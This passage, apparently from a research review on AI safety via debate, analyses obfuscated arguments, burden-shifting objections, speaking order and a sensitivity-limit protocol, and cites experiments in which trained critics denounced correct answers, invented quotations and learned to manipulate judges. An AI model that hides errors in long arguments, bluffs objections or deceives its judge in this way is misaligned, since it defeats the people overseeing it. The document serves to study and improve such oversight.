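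The sign fails if the opponent could not have found a flaw, if the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent could have, or if the honest debater knows but cannot explain why. Barnes and Christiano include all three possibilities in their account of obfuscated arguments. Their example of the third is an intuition gained from seeing many cases, which also makes the second debate difficult.

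The opponent's average success rate in past debates would mislead the judge, who needs to know how often the opponent finds the flaw in the kind of false argument a dishonest debater would choose. An opponent who refutes 90% of ordinary bad arguments may refute almost none of those that spread the doubt evenly over a thousand steps, and training rewards dishonest proponents for finding such arguments. Burden-shifting further weakens the evidence that an opponent's failure to find a flaw provides. Under the old default, opponents who could find a flaw had a strong incentive to show it. If they can also win by claiming that nobody could find one, they may simply not have looked.

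The comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contain two ideas for telling when a flaw would have been found. One commenter observed that an obfuscated argument has to spread its possible error over many leaves, and that this may often be difficult in a way people could recognise. If researchers could work out when an error can be spread like this, judges could uphold the objection only in those cases. The commenter suggested trying to construct an obfuscated argument for a primality test to see what makes it difficult.

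The reply to this comment suggested looking at what happens when one debater has more resources. If the task is to find the best example of something, a debater who can think for longer will usually find a better one, so the judge can see whether the result changes when the other side gets the extra time. This wouldn't help with factoring, where the gap between knowing nothing and having a factor is too wide for a moderate amount of extra time to make a difference.

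### Testing the proponent with planted questions

The same post proposes a more direct test. Suppose Alice claims that a large number has no prime factor in any of the ranges she lists. Bob cannot say which claim is false, but he can multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate to make the same sort of claims about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can prove the copy wrong if it denies that there is a factor in a range that contains one. If the copy fails the test, Bob may continue the debate on the question about his product. Otherwise, he must return to choosing a step in Alice's original argument.

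This works only if Bob can invent a question of the right kind along with its answer, and Alice cannot tell it from a real one. The post gives a case where the first condition fails. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. If the puzzle is to find an input that produces some fixed output, Bob cannot plant an answer, because making up a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. But if he may choose the output, he can pick an input, compute the output and ask Alice for the input.

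Bob would also struggle with an obfuscated argument about physics. He would need a similar argument with a false step that only he knew about, but he is a copy of Alice and learned from the same data.

Another commenter pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". The person replying for the post agreed that this would count against Alice only if the planted questions were about as hard as the real ones, and said they did not know a useful way to make that requirement precise. Without that requirement, Alice can admit that she cannot factor Bob's number and still maintain that her claims about the original number are correct.

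### Weighing two whole arguments against each other

In the Bernoulli debate, the honest side had a short, persuasive argument. The judge could have compared it with the dishonest argument and chosen the better one, without finding the faulty step or deciding whether anyone could. Barnes and colleagues considered this but avoided it because they wanted each verdict to depend on whether one very small claim was correct, which they thought was more likely to keep working in subjects the judge did not understand. Barnes likened comparing the two arguments to listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand at all, each saying the other's argument has a flaw.

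The team also had reason to be cautious from its early free-text debates, in which dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and drew attention away from the weak parts of their case. Even very smart, motivated judges did not reliably reach the right answer after about an hour, and the team was aiming for better than 90% accuracy in ten minutes. Often the dishonest side broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this breakdown than when the honest debater made a constructive case. The later rules therefore had both sides present an argument, but still based the verdict on a single disputed point.

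More recent experiments with AI debaters suggest that an honest debater may struggle to learn to win such a comparison. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when the first debater has given a flawed solution, persuading the judge to adopt the correct one appears considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. It also concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrict them.

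An ideal judge could weigh whole arguments safely by giving unchecked ones almost no weight. Suppose the perpetual motion argument had made the judge 95% confident that the jets were equal, and the dishonest debater had replied with a 1,024-step argument that passed ten random checks. By the earlier calculation, this reply should reduce the judge's confidence by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. In effect, the judge would be shifting the burden. A real judge who had found ten plausible steps correct would probably be swayed much more. And if the honest debater's only argument were also 1,024 steps long, even an ideal judge would have almost no evidence for either side.

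## How the same objections defeat true but complex arguments

Under burden-shifting, an honest debater who faces the false 1,024-step argument can object that it contains a mistake somewhere but is too complex for anyone to find it. A dishonest debater can raise the same objection, word for word, against the true 1,024-step argument. In that case, the honest debater is defending the argument and the objector has invented the doubt. Barnes and Christiano described both cases in 2020 and could see no obvious way to tell them apart.

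### What the judge sees

Suppose the judge hears the objection, questions both debaters and then checks ten steps at random. The judge can see only the left-hand column of this table.

| What happens in the debate | If the argument is true | If the argument is false |
|---|---|---|
| The proponent presents 1,024 steps and says that together they prove the conclusion | An honest debater believes this | A dishonest debater knows the conclusion is false |
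| The objector says there is a mistake somewhere that nobody can find | A dishonest debater is making this up | An honest debater is right |
| Asked about any single step, the objector gives it a 0.1% chance of being wrong | The step is correct | The step is almost certainly correct |
| The proponent replies that the risk of error is too small to matter | It is | It is not |
| The judge checks ten steps and finds them all correct | Always | 99% of the time |

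If the dishonest debater copies what an honest one would say, the two transcripts differ only when a check covers the false step, which happens in about 1% of debates. A judge who accepts the true argument 95% of the time must therefore accept the false one at least 94% of the time, whatever rule they use to interpret the debaters' statements. Burden-shifting can lower both rates, but it can't widen the gap between them beyond about one percentage point.

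Shifting the burden also makes dishonesty easier. A debater can now block a true answer with a one-sentence objection that fits any long argument on any subject, which would not have helped under the old default. Making that objection takes much less work than building an obfuscated argument for a false answer.

### When the two cases stay indistinguishable

The two cases look alike only if the judge learns little from spot checks. For that to happen, a few errors must be enough to overturn the true argument, and random checks must be likely to miss them.

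The judge must also learn little from the objector's failure to name a flaw. In the mirror case, the dishonest objector may have searched the whole argument and found no flaw. The honest proponent, a copy of the same model, may know that such a search is feasible, but the objector can deny this, and the judge has no record of the search.

Independent evidence about the conclusion, like Barnes's perpetual motion argument, can also break the symmetry. If a burden-shifting rule required such evidence from every objector, it would rule out the one-sentence objection to a true conclusion, because a dishonest objector has no sound reason to reject one. However, the objector could meet the requirement with an obfuscated argument for the opposite answer. The honest debater could not refute that argument and would have to object that it is too complex to check. The judge would then have two long arguments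 and the same objection to each. Upholding both objections would leave the true answer unproved, while dismissing both would leave the judge with arguments for two contradictory answers. Requiring independent evidence therefore protects true answers only on subjects where an honest debater can usually expose a false reason quickly.

### Honest arguments from the physics debates

The 2020 physics debates suggest that some true arguments in practice rest on many claims, where an error in any one could undermine the conclusion. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published had this weakness, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete.

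Suppose such an argument contained 60 claims. A dishonest objector could grant that each was 99% likely to be true and, by treating the risks of error as independent, still claim a 45% chance of at least one error. The judge would find it hard to call 99% too low for any particular claim, since few people could be more confident than that about a step in an unfamiliar physics problem.

Following the dispute down to a leaf did not help much either. Where the debaters disagreed most, the honest one gave the claim close to 100% and the dishonest one gave it 96%. A judge who was 97% sure of the claim would be closer to the dishonest debater's figure, even though the claim was true, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

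These are a few examples written by people working on the problem. A reader asked whether the team had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, and Barnes replied that it had not done so systematically. If outside experts could find the flaws easily, a judge would have more reason to trust an argument in which the opponent found none, and true arguments would be easier to defend.

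### Critics that learned to reject correct answers

Training might teach an objector to use an all-purpose complaint in every debate. In July 2026 a team from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported a similar result in an experiment. One copy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged the solution. The team trained both debaters by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. The critic earned reward by persuading the judge to reject the solution, whether or not it was correct.

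The proposals' accuracy on problems held back from training rose in every run. With the Llama judge, it rose faster than when the proposer argued to the judge alone, though not as fast as when the team rewarded correct answers directly. But in the version where the critic spoke twice, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language as incomplete or short of a full proof. Wrongful rejections increased more slowly and by less when the judge was Qwen, which was almost always right at the start.

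The solutions could improve while the judge became worse at recognising correct ones because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and relied on which did better than the rest. If a judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average. Such a judge can be useful for training even when its rejection of a particular answer is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. With the two 1,024-step arguments, however, the rejection rates can differ by at most about one percentage point, which leaves very little to learn from.

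The experiment shows that critics can learn to make spurious objections, but it does not show obfuscation itself, because the solutions were short, nobody had hidden an error in them, and a competent judge could have checked whether they were complete. The published curves also came from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and suggests that this is why the team weakened it by restricting the length of its reasoning.

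That paper, from Google DeepMind, used harder problems and stronger models, and its results were more encouraging. The critic again received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. In preliminary runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, but with a limit of 50 to 150 words, the judge's verdicts stayed much more reliable than they did without a critic. The accuracy of the solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic.

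The critics became less honest during training despite the word limit. Their instructions usually told them to confirm correct solutions, and early on they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded anything. Some of their complaints identified real gaps in the reasoning. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often accepted them. A short limit also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error.

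A critic that stays fixed during training cannot learn to reject everything, but it is unclear whether it would be good enough. The DeepMind team's preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling in place of training. According to the DeepMind paper, they found that a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

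### How often weak judges reject true answers

Judges reject some correct answers even when nobody argues against them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that rejected 16.2% of correct answers on a set of mathematics problems. In another test, a specialised scoring model accepted only 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. In general, though, language models acting as judges more often accept wrong answers than reject correct ones.

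Adding a critic can reduce wrongful rejections if the critic is free to agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training. A stronger model proposed an answer, a copy of that model decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged. Under the critic's instructions, both sides could win if the answer was correct and the critic endorsed it. The table shows the correct answers each judge rejected as a percentage of all answers it judged.

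| Judge | Task | Answer alone | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 21.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 10.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 4.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 13.8% | 11.4% | 7.5% |

About 60% of the answers that Opus 4.5 judged were correct, and on its own it rejected around a third of the correct ones. Once it could read the critic's opening, it rejected about 1% of them. A critic who looks for a flaw and reports that there isn't one can therefore do a lot to protect a true answer. The judge loses that evidence when the critic is rewarded for getting answers rejected, since the critic will then object whether or not there is a flaw. However, critics who are allowed to agree sometimes endorse wrong answers, which happened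 for 7% to 20% of all answers, depending on the models.

Even these critics objected to some correct answers, in less than 2% of all answers to the grid puzzles but 3% to 11% of the programming answers. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a judge can check objections more easily in the grid puzzles. Each puzzle comes with several worked examples, which quickly expose a false rule, whereas a false account of what a program does can convince a judge who cannot run it. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped the line that lowered a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated its trace.

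On this account, a false claim that an argument is too complex to check should be even harder to expose than a false objection to a particular part of the argument, because it gives the judge nothing specific to test.

An honest proponent may also abandon a correct answer when challenged. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studies systems in which one model answers a question, another reviews the answer, and the first can then revise it. In one example, a weak reviewer confidently rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, citing a theorem about circles, and the first model changed its answer to 7. If an honest debater did this under rules that let a proponent concede an objection, it would lose a true answer before the judge had to decide anything.

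### Changing who speaks last

The MATS critics also benefited from speaking last. In the longer version of the debate, some learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in their final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Several proposed remedies change the order of speeches or what debaters may say at the end.

The simplest remedy is to let the proposer reply last. The DeepMind team tried this with its weakened judge, and the additional reply kept the judge's verdicts more accurate during training. The solutions became nearly as accurate as they had been with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. However, the proposer learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic, and did not always use the reply to explain the mathematics.

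More speeches can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals from both sides reduced Qwen3-4B's wrongful rejections from 11.4% to 7.5% of all answers but raised its wrongful acceptances from 11.1% to 14.9%. The rebuttals rarely changed the stronger judges' verdicts.

Another option is to forbid new arguments in the closing speeches, as American policy debate does. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, the former competitor who now works on AI debate proposes a stricter version. Each side must set out its whole case at the start, and any later argument must respond directly to something new. This would prevent a critic from agreeing with a solution and then attacking a step that it could have questioned earlier. But the judge must recognise which arguments are new, and a critic can get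 around the rule by saying in its first speech that "several steps" lack justification and naming them at the end. The rule would also prevent an honest critic from pointing out a real error that it finds late.

The rule fits recursive debate less easily because every round is supposed to introduce new subclaims. The same commenter suggests requiring each argument in a recursive debate to contest the current leaf rather than a claim higher up the tree. A debater could then no longer object halfway through that the whole argument is too complex. An honest objector would have to raise that objection at the start, before seeing how the proponent supports each claim.

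*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the ban with human judges. In the experiment, 369 people read AI-written debates about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. The sides took turns to set the scene, argue and rebut, and the rebuttals could not introduce new evidence. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. The side that spoke first therefore won about six debates in ten whether or not it was right, even though the other side always had the last word.

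The experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so part of the gap may be due to two of the stories being easier. The debaters had also not trained against these judges, so they had no chance to learn to save an attack for the end. *When Order Matters* (2026) also found a first-speaker advantage, in discussions where several AI models speak in turn and the majority decides. Giving the proposer both the first and last speech, as policy debate does, could therefore favour the proposer twice.

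If both debaters give their final statements simultaneously, neither can tailor theirs to the other's, and nobody has to choose who speaks last. Elasky and colleagues ran every round this way, although the judge still read the critic's speech second. The commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* points out that both sides would still have a reason to save their best arguments for the end unless new arguments were also banned. The commenter also mentions letting a debater give up a little reward for another round, which would allow a proposer to answer a late bluff.

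These rules work against objections that depend on surprise. The claim that the true 1,024-step argument has a flaw nobody can find doesn't depend on surprise, so a dishonest objector can make it in the first speech and repeat it in every later one. An honest proponent who has the last word can invite the judge to check a few more steps, but a dishonest proponent of the false argument would do the same, and those steps would almost certainly be correct too.

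## Objecting that a conclusion is too sensitive to small errors

An honest proponent cannot disprove the claim that a long argument contains a flaw nobody can find. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that replaces this objection with one that either side can check by calculation. The objector must show that the conclusion is too sensitive, meaning that a few well-hidden errors among the subclaims would overturn it. This depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion, which everyone can see, so nobody has to know which subclaims are true.

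### One round of the protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the conclusion is true if all the subclaims are" or "the conclusion is true if most of them are". They also agree on a sensitivity limit and the number of levels.

Alice, the proponent, opens with her answer to the question. She splits it into subclaims and states whether each one is true or false. She loses immediately if applying the combining rule to these values does not give her answer. She also loses if people cannot easily confirm that correct values for the subclaims would give the correct value for the conclusion.

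Bob, the objector, then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in Alice's values. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her value for it by splitting the subclaim again. At the last level, the judge rules on a single subclaim, and Alice wins if her value is correct.

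Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that does social science research and has to justify a statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 relevant papers, and everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of them are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. Alice says 66 of these subclaims are true. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 of the 99 subclaims are true, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

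If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single bad paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object instead that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors.

In both cases Bob needs to understand only how the argument fits together. This suits an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument.

### Fractional block sensitivity

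Bob calculates fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask to settle something. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's stated values for exactly those subclaims would reverse the conclusion. If she claims 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive set, but if she claims only 50, any one of them does.

A dishonest Alice could pick a sensitive set at random and put all her errors there. Bob may check any subclaim, so she wants each one to have a low probability of being wrong. If the lowest she can make the largest of these probabilities is 1/ρ, then the fractional block sensitivity is ρ. The higher ρ is, the better she can hide a fatal error.

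Finding ρ is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which one maximises or minimises a sum subject to limits on other sums. Give each sensitive set B a weight w(B) of zero or more, then:

- maximise the total of w(B) over all sensitive sets,
- subject to this limit: for each subclaim, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1.

The largest possible total is ρ. Alice should choose each set with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. The limit then guarantees that each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ.

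Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. In this case, the dual describes Bob's search. Give each subclaim i a weight t(i) of zero or more, then:

- minimise the total of t(i) over all subclaims,
- subject to this limit: within each sensitive set, the weights add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is also ρ. Bob draws subclaim i with probability t(i)/ρ. Every sensitive set has weight at least 1, so the subclaim he draws is in any given sensitive set with probability at least 1/ρ, wherever Alice has put her errors.

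If 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Overturning the majority requires reversing at least 17 of the 66, so every sensitive set has a weight of at least 1. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. The table shows how this total changes with the support Alice claims.

| Papers claimed in support, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Fractional block sensitivity |
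|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

If a conclusion needs all n of its subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive set on its own and must have a weight of 1, so the value is n. The value also depends on what Alice says about the subclaims. If she denies such a conclusion and names one subclaim as false, only a mistake about that subclaim could make her wrong, so the value is 1. Under this measure, checking takes the least work for a refutation that names the false step and the most for a proof that depends on every step.

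### Exposing a false objection

The two linear programs can also settle disputes about the objection itself. If Bob wrongly says that the 66-paper argument exceeds the sensitivity limit of 4, Alice can publish the weights of 1/17. These satisfy the dual's requirement and add up to less than 4, which proves that the sensitivity is below 4. If Alice claims 50 supporting papers and denies that her argument is fragile, Bob can prove a sensitivity of at least 50 by pointing to 50 separate papers, any one of which would reverse her conclusion. A computer can check either proof without the human judge.

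The all-purpose complaints that critics made in the MATS experiment would therefore fail here, because a bluffing objector has to make a claim about arithmetic that the proponent can show is wrong.

The calculation is easy in these examples because the supporting papers are interchangeable. A complicated combining rule could be much harder to analyse, since 99 subclaims have more than 10^29 possible subsets. Li and colleagues assume the combining rule is simple. People also have to judge whether the rule is right for the subject, because the calculation doesn't test whether 66 sound papers supporting an assumption would justify it.

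### The chance of exposing a lie

Suppose Alice's answer is false but her stated values pass both the consistency check and the sensitivity check. Let B be the set of subclaims whose values she has misstated. If every value in B were corrected, the combining rule would produce the true answer, which is the opposite of hers, so B is a sensitive set. Bob's weights within B therefore add up to at least 1, while his total weight is at most ρ, so he draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

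When this happens, Alice defends another false value at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. Over d levels, Bob leads her to a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With 99 subclaims per split and three levels, the tree has 99^3 leaves, or 970,299. If each split has a sensitivity of at most 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 4^3, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false answer in each debate. Running 191 debates gives him at least a 95% chance of exposing it, and the judge has to rule on only 191 leaves.

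The saving is possible because the limit forces a dishonest Alice to tell many lies. If she claims 66 out of 99 at every split, she relies on 287,496 leaves, and at least 4,913 of them must be false for her conclusion to be false. Barnes and Christiano's condition for trusting a large argument is that a random search would find its flaws. The protocol turns this condition into a number, and Alice loses if her argument fails to meet it.

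The theorem also assumes that the judge evaluates every leaf correctly. An honest Alice then wins every time, so one loss in 191 debates proves that her answer is false. But if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191. Researchers would instead have to estimate her loss rate, which is 1% if she is honest and about 2.5% if she is lying as cautiously as the limit allows. Telling these rates apart reliably would take several hundred debates.

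### No saving on the two 1,024-step arguments

Each split in the 1,024-step arguments produces two subclaims that must both be true, so its sensitivity is 2. Over ten levels, the sensitivities multiply to 2^10, or 1,024. Bob's best probabilities are a half for each subclaim, so under the protocol he chooses between them at random, which the honest debater could already do. A 95% chance of reaching the one false leaf requires 3,067 debates, about three times as many rulings as reading every leaf once would take.

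Regrouping the steps doesn't help. If Alice presented all 1,024 at once, there would be one level with a sensitivity of 1,024. If she used 32 groups of 32, there would be two levels with a sensitivity of 32 each, and 32 squared is again 1,024.

A limit of 4 per split would reject neither argument, since both have only 2 per split. The limit matters only in combination with the number of levels. Under the settings that handled the tree with 970,299 leaves (a limit of 4 and three levels), the longest argument Alice could make in which every step matters has 64 steps. These settings therefore reject both the false 1,024-step argument and the true one. Settings that allow ten levels accept both arguments, and the judge then has to do as much work as before. The calculation cannot distinguish the two arguments because they have the same structure and their proponents state the same values for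 every leaf.

Many arguments have this structure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural way to split up any step-by-step check. The proponent claims that both halves of the steps are correct, then divides each half again until only single steps remain. The sensitivity is 2 at every level and multiplies across levels to equal the number of steps.

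### Why no other protocol does better without new assumptions

Li and colleagues also prove that this limitation is unavoidable under their model of human judgement. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole argument tree and can question Alice freely. The checker can also submit a limited number of leaves for human judgement, choosing each one based on the previous answers.

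Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks about m leaves. The checker is more likely to ask about some leaves than others, so the proof uses the first linear program to find a set of leaves that it will probably miss, but where reversing the answers would overturn the conclusion. The proof then compares two situations that differ only in the correct answers for those leaves. The checker behaves identically in both unless it asks about one of them, which happens with probability at most m/ρ^d. A checker that gives the right verdict at least 95% of the time in both situations must therefore ask about at least 0.9ρ^d leaves. For the 1,024-step arguments, that means at least 922.

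The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn what people would say about a leaf is to ask them. It also requires the leaves to be different questions, because if all 1,024 were the same, one answer would settle them all. Finally, it assumes that Alice uses the same strategy in both situations, so nothing she says reveals which one the checker is in.

In classical complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the result of a very large computation because the verifier knows exactly how the computation works and can rewrite it as algebra. Li and colleagues think doing this with human judgement is implausible, since it would require something like reading the code that implements that judgement. They leave open whether a milder departure from treating judgement as a black box would help, or whether Bob could exploit his ability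 to solve the same problems as Alice.

In her comments on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes similarly hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to see quickly which branch contains a flaw. Judges could then trust some arguments that are both long and fragile. The sensitivity limit doesn't take this understanding into account. Under the limit of 4 and three levels, Alice loses with a correct 1,024-step proof even if Bob knows enough mathematics to find any error in a minute.

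### What Alice must be able to answer

An honest Alice is certain to win only if she can find a tree of subclaims in which every split stays within the sensitivity limit. Because she cannot predict which subclaims Bob will draw, she must be able to produce the subclaims at any point in the tree and know the correct value of each one. In a debate with three levels and 99 subclaims per split, she states only 297 values but must be able to state nearly a million.

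If the protocol did not require this knowledge, robust arguments would be easy to find but useless, as Irving explained in a reply to Barnes. Mathematicians can re-encode a computation as algebra over a finite number system, so that the encoded version always contains plenty of independent evidence for the result. A single error in the original then shows up almost everywhere in the encoding, much as a good error-correcting code spreads each piece of a message over many symbols. But the encoded values combine huge numbers of the original ones, and Alice may have no feasible way to compute them.

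RSA-2048 shows that an argument can be robust to small errors without being one that Alice knows how to make. Suppose she argues that the number has a prime factor in one of ten ranges by saying which range contains one. This argument has a sensitivity of 1, because one factor is enough and the answers for the other ranges don't change the conclusion. It would be ideal, but she cannot say which range is right without factoring the number. She can instead prove that a primality test is reliable, and she knows every step of that proof, but its sensitivity grows with its length.

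A model that reaches an answer by intuition may not know the subclaims either. The protocol then gives it no way to win honestly, no matter how little small errors would affect the conclusion.

### Which real arguments are robust

Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors expect empirical science and legal argument to do well, because people in these fields often reach conclusions by adding up many uncertain pieces of evidence. If two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, that remains the majority finding even if up to a sixth of all the studies are badly flawed.

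Barnes described the 2025 paper's requirement more narrowly when another reader asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. She said it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all of its steps. In 2020, she and Christiano had written that "many important decisions" could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check at random.

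Most real arguments probably mix the two kinds of structure. Suppose a study's conclusion depends on five assumptions, and about two thirds of the literature supports each one. Multiplying a factor of 5 for the assumptions by a factor of about 4 for the majority behind each one gives a total of around 20, which is easily manageable. The honest physics arguments from 2020 might have had about 60 claims when complete. If all of them were essential, the total would be 60, and the judge would do better to read the whole argument.

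Alice can sometimes make an argument more robust by claiming less. For example, instead of claiming that a program contains no bugs, which depends on every line, she could claim that it passes at least 80% of a large set of tests, which can be true despite some errors. But the weaker claim may not be enough for someone deciding whether to run the program in a hospital.

Another idea is to add redundancy. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. The paper uses a similar condition to let a single AI system prove its answers without an opponent. Redundancy protects a conclusion from occasional human mistakes but does little against a hidden lie. Suppose Alice supports each of the 1,024 steps with 99 pieces of evidence that she says are true. To make one step false, she needs only 50 false pieces among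 more than 101,000. Each majority has a sensitivity of 1.98, so the total sensitivity rises from 1,024 to about 2,028, and Bob's search takes about twice as long.

Giving several separate arguments for the conclusion has the same limitation, because a dishonest Alice needs only one false step in each of a majority of them. Separate arguments help when they are also short. Five ten-step arguments, with a majority needed to support the conclusion, have a total sensitivity of about 17. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments could plausibly have done more with independent lines of evidence. By this measure, that would have helped only if each line had been much simpler than the arguments they gave.

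Redundancy protects against honest mistakes only if the mistakes are independent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that nobody can confirm that they are independent just by asking people about each piece of evidence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, whose author had not had it checked by anyone working on debate, uses standard statistics to calculate that if the errors in different pieces of evidence have a correlation of even 0.01, any number of pieces is worth no more than 100 independent ones. In the literature example, all 66 supporting papers might rely on the same faulty dataset. Bob will expose the fault with his first draw if the judge can recognise it, but otherwise no number of draws will help.

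Nobody has measured how many important questions have robust arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate-trained systems. One requirement is that small errors in the inputs would not change the outcome of a debate. The team was not yet sure how to support this claim, so it left the evidence for it blank.

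Jacob Pfau suggested a test in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who does not see it, has to decide whether the proof uses some other theorem. Checking that a proof is valid would not settle this, because a dishonest debater could present a different valid proof. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like for such a question, which resembles the research advice people would want to ask an advanced system for. Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without any human translations to learn from, where there may be no compact, robust argument for the answer.

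### What the stronger guarantees add

Prover-estimator debate handles the same class of robust arguments, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over a set of questions. A system could therefore lie about a small fraction of them, such as the most important plan out of 10,000. The sensitivity protocol's guarantee is worst-case, meaning it applies to each question separately. If Alice gives a false answer about that one plan, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing her in each debate about it.

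The protocols also differ in what Bob has to learn. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a good reply to any strategy Alice commits to, but he may need a different one whenever she changes her strategy. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In the sensitivity protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. Bob solves the same linear program against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a suitable tree wins against every Bob.

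Having a dominant strategy should make training easier, because neither debater has to keep adapting to the other. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover-estimator debates and attributed the poor results to a mismatch between the game's theoretical guarantees and what happens in training. A dominant strategy removes one source of that mismatch, but the training signal may still be weak. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a careful liar can win up to 63 of every 64 debates, so being honest increases reward by less than 2%. Li and colleagues report no training experiments.

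Honesty is dominant only when Alice has a robust argument for the truth. Otherwise, the rule can reward her for overstating the evidence for a true conclusion. For example, if 55 of the 99 papers support the assumption, her conclusion is true, but reporting this accurately gives a sensitivity of 9.2, and she loses under a limit of 4. If she instead claims that 66 papers support it, she passes the check, and Bob has only a one in six chance of drawing one of the 11 papers she lied about.

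She can also exploit the limit to defend a false answer. If the true answer has only a fragile argument, she always loses by giving it, but she can win with a false answer that has a robust-looking argument whenever Bob's draws miss her lies. Requiring her to win a long series of debates would reduce the reward for lying, but the honest answer would still get no reward. On questions like these, training would favour whichever answer Alice can present as robust, even if she knows it is false.

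## Penalties for unverified claims and fees for objections

Under the sensitivity limit, a careful liar can still win 63 of every 64 debates. Designers could make the loss in the 64th much larger by fining a proponent whose claim fails a check. They could also charge a fee for unchecked claims, or for objections, since critics who object without a fee may learn to object to everything, as the MATS critics did. These ideas lead to four rules, which differ in who is charged and when.

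| Rule | Who pays | When | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark claims that lack checked evidence and tell the judge to discount them | The debater making the claim, who loses influence over the judge | Before the verdict | Citing evidence that someone can confirm |
| Charge for each unverified claim | The debater making the claim | On making it, whether it is true or false | Making fewer claims |
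| Fine a debater whose claim fails a random check | The debater who made the claim | Only after the check fails | Avoiding claims that would probably fail |
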